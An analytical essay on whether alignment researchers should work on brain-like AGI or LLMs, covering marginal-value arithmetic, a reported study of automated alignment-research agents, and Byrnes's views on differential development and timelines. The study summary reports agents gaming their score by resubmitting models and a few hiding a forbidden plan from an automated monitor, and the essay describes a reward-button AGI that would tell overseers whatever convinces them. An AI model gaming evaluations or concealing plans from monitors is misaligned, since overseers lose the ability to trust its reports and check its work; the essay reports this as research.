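The following numbers are invented. Suppose LLM-based AGI and brain-like AGI each have a probability of 0.4, and the remaining 0.2 covers everything else. Of 1,000 alignment researchers, 950 work on LLMs and 50 on brain-like AGI. With logarithmic returns, the value of one more person is proportional to

probability ÷ number of people.

The value of an extra person is 0.4/50 = 0.008 on brain-like AGI and 0.4/950 = 0.00042 on LLMs, so it is 19 times as high on brain-like AGI.

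If 450 more people will join the brain-like work in time to matter, whatever anyone does today, the ratio falls to (0.4/500) ÷ (0.4/950) = 1.9. If LLM-based AGI keeps its probability of 0.4, brain-like AGI needs a probability of about 0.21 for the ratio to be 1, since 0.21/500 is about the same as 0.4/950. Without the newcomers, it would need a probability of only 0.021.

| Assumption | People on LLMs | People on brain-like AGI | Value of one more person on brain-like AGI (LLMs = 1) |
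|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers stay the same | 950 | 50 | 19 |
| 450 people join the brain-like work anyway | 950 | 500 | 1.9 |
| 450 join, and brain-like work done now is a tenth as useful | 950 | 500 | 0.19 |
| Both groups grow tenfold | 9,500 | 500 | 19 |

The third row applies Ord's guess about nearsightedness only to brain-like AGI, and that is enough to make LLM work about five times as valuable. The last row has the same 500 people working on brain-like AGI as the second, but the ratio returns to 19 because the LLM field has also grown.

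Why the 450 people join also matters. If they would come anyway, perhaps because of an impressive demonstration, today's researchers are a small part of a large total. If they come because today's researchers wrote the textbooks and defined the problems, Cotton-Barratt's second model applies, and the value of early work depends on how little people have done so far. That could bring the ratio back to around 19. Early researchers on brain-like AGI can make this second case more likely by choosing work that makes the field easier to join, such as writing clear problem statements and building small test environments.

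The model assumes that the work does no harm, that the two problems are equally hard, and that the people are interchangeable, though a specialist in the hypothalamus would be of little use in testing a coding agent. It leaves out research that helps with both kinds of AGI, and the chance that the first kind to arrive decides what happens with the other. The logarithm also fits very small fields poorly, because it implies that the first person's work is almost infinitely valuable, when a field may need a dozen people before it achieves anything.

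### Whether LLMs can do the research later

Some of this research could wait if LLMs were able to do it. In the formula, automated researchers would count as newcomers who join in time, and there could be far more than 450 of them.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports a limited test of this at Anthropic. The researchers gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten faults to fix in small open models, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Five agents worked in parallel on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read what the others had found, proposed a training method, submitted its code to an automated monitor for approval, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and received a score.

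For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7 would have closed half the gap to 1. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so a method that brought no improvement on one test got zero overall, however well it did on the others. They also rejected methods that significantly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

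The agents' top-scoring methods also reduced all ten faults on tests the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on one of the faults, spent up to eight hours developing ideas. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the researchers earned $150.

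The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. If all 150 methods had been equally good, luck would have put the top score more than two and a half standard errors too high. The results on unseen tests are better evidence that the methods work.

One experiment came closer to what a laboratory might do with a future model. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten faults, against 72% for the version that Anthropic released. The training took only about 2,400 examples. An earlier study, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reported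 that agents had also outperformed people at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision, a central problem of oversight.

These agents worked on problems where they could measure their success with a score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge. Nobody can test for a fault that nobody has noticed, and a fault that appears only after days of independent work would give the agents far fewer chances to learn, so alignment might improve more slowly than capability. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope that chance would raise its score. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer.

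The lack of tests is worst for brain-like AGI, because no such system exists. LLM agents could still do parts of Byrnes's programme, such as trying thousands of reward functions on small RL agents or attacking a sandbox to find its weaknesses. They might also prove theorems about learned models of the world, though someone would first have to think of a theorem worth proving. They couldn't do much to speed up experiments on the hypothalamus, which need living animals. If LLMs will be able to do the parts that a program can score, people can help now by turning vague questions into ones that a program can score.

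Byrnes says he is "all for" getting help from LLMs, but he expects them to remain useful tools, like a search engine or a programming environment, and never to become independent researchers. The study's results partly contradict this, because the agents chose their own directions and did no better in 30 runs that began with a human's idea than in 30 without one. But they mostly reworked published methods, and on sycophancy, 98% of their attempts used variations on one approach. Byrnes would expect this from systems that are good at applying ideas people already have.

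Byrnes mainly objects to relying on brain-like AI itself for alignment research. A misaligned AI would not care whether its solution worked. His *Reward button alignment* describes an AGI that gets its reward when people press a physical button, so it would want them to press it much as an addict wants a drug. He thinks its owners could use the button to make it earn money, because they could check their bank account and wait before pressing. They couldn't check alignment research this way, since the AGI would try to produce whatever convinced them, and people have often found wrong ideas about alignment convincing.

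He also thinks a brain-like AI's help with alignment research would come too late. By the time it could contribute, it would need only a bit more trial and error to reach superintelligence, while alignment would still require new concepts and anticipating problems nobody had yet seen. This objection depends on a sharp takeoff. If brain-like AI spent several years at roughly human level, people could use it as they now use LLMs, and the more serious problem would be checking its work.

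### Whether studying the brain hastens the danger

Work on the safety of brain-like AGI could also help someone build it, and even a small speedup would take away a lot of research time. In the example with 50 researchers, bringing AGI forward by one month would remove about four person-years of preparation. With 500 researchers, it would remove about 42, and people working on every other aspect of AI safety would lose the month as well.

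Byrnes's answer is differential technological development, the principle that people should speed up protective knowledge and avoid speeding up dangerous knowledge. He applies it to the brain by separating the question of how its learning algorithm works from the question of what its reward function contains. He says neuroscientists have written thousands of papers on the first and practically none directly on the second. The two questions are mostly independent, because a scientist studying how rats learn needs only one thing they like and one they dislike, such as cheese and electric shocks. Likewise, researchers could probably learn a lot about the circuits behind compassion without finding out how the cortex learns.

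He rates working out the details of the learning algorithm at minus 5 points on his 5-point scale, and writes about the cortex as little as he can. He also took a point off the programme for checking his neuroscience because parts of it come uncomfortably close to working out those details. Because he withholds some of his reasons, readers can't fully assess his claims about computing power and takeoff.

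The separation is sensible but incomplete. Byrnes argues publicly that a fairly simple algorithm exists, that training it would cost very little, and that the cortex is proof it can work. This could encourage an ambitious programmer to try building it. Some reward functions, such as curiosity, also make systems more capable. Researchers can limit the harm by focusing on rewards that affect what an agent cares about, and by studying the hypothalamus and brainstem before the cortex.

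However, thousands of neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers are already looking for the algorithm, so a few dozen safety researchers who avoid looking for it are unlikely to speed up its discovery much. Research on LLMs has had the same side effect. Training on people's ratings, which began partly as alignment research, helped turn language models into popular products.

Byrnes also warns that people trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can easily present a public backlash against LLMs as support for their own projects. In his experience, almost all of them describe their work in safe-sounding terms, such as "controllability" or "robustness", and he thinks most are sincere but mistaken. Campaigners who want to slow AGI down therefore have reason to say that they object to any AGI nobody knows how to align.

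### Five years or twenty-five

Byrnes doesn't think it is "terribly decision-relevant" whether superintelligence is 5 years away or 25. He points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for climate change, infrastructure and their own retirement. Even if superintelligence is 25 years away, he thinks he is more likely to die because of it than from all other causes combined. He therefore thinks people should prepare for both possibilities, and he spends little time trying to work out which is right.

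That is a good answer to anyone who thinks a danger 25 years away needs no attention. It also makes sense for Byrnes, and for a neuroscientist with similar skills, because on either date their next step would be to find out how human social instincts work.

Funders should care whether AGI is five or 25 years away, because a year's delay would use up a much larger share of the remaining time on the earlier date, and the best use of their money would change. With five years left, the money should go to people who can already do the research and to plans that might be ready in time, even crude ones. With 25, training students and checking the underlying neuroscience would probably achieve more. The date should also matter to students, since a five-year doctorate would take all the remaining time if AGI is five years away, but a fifth of it if AGI is 25 years away.

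Anyone who is confident that LLMs will become AGI within about five years should give preparing for brain-like AGI low priority, since even Byrnes sees almost no need for it in that case. The value of his programme therefore depends less on when brain-like AGI would arrive than on whether LLMs become AGI first.
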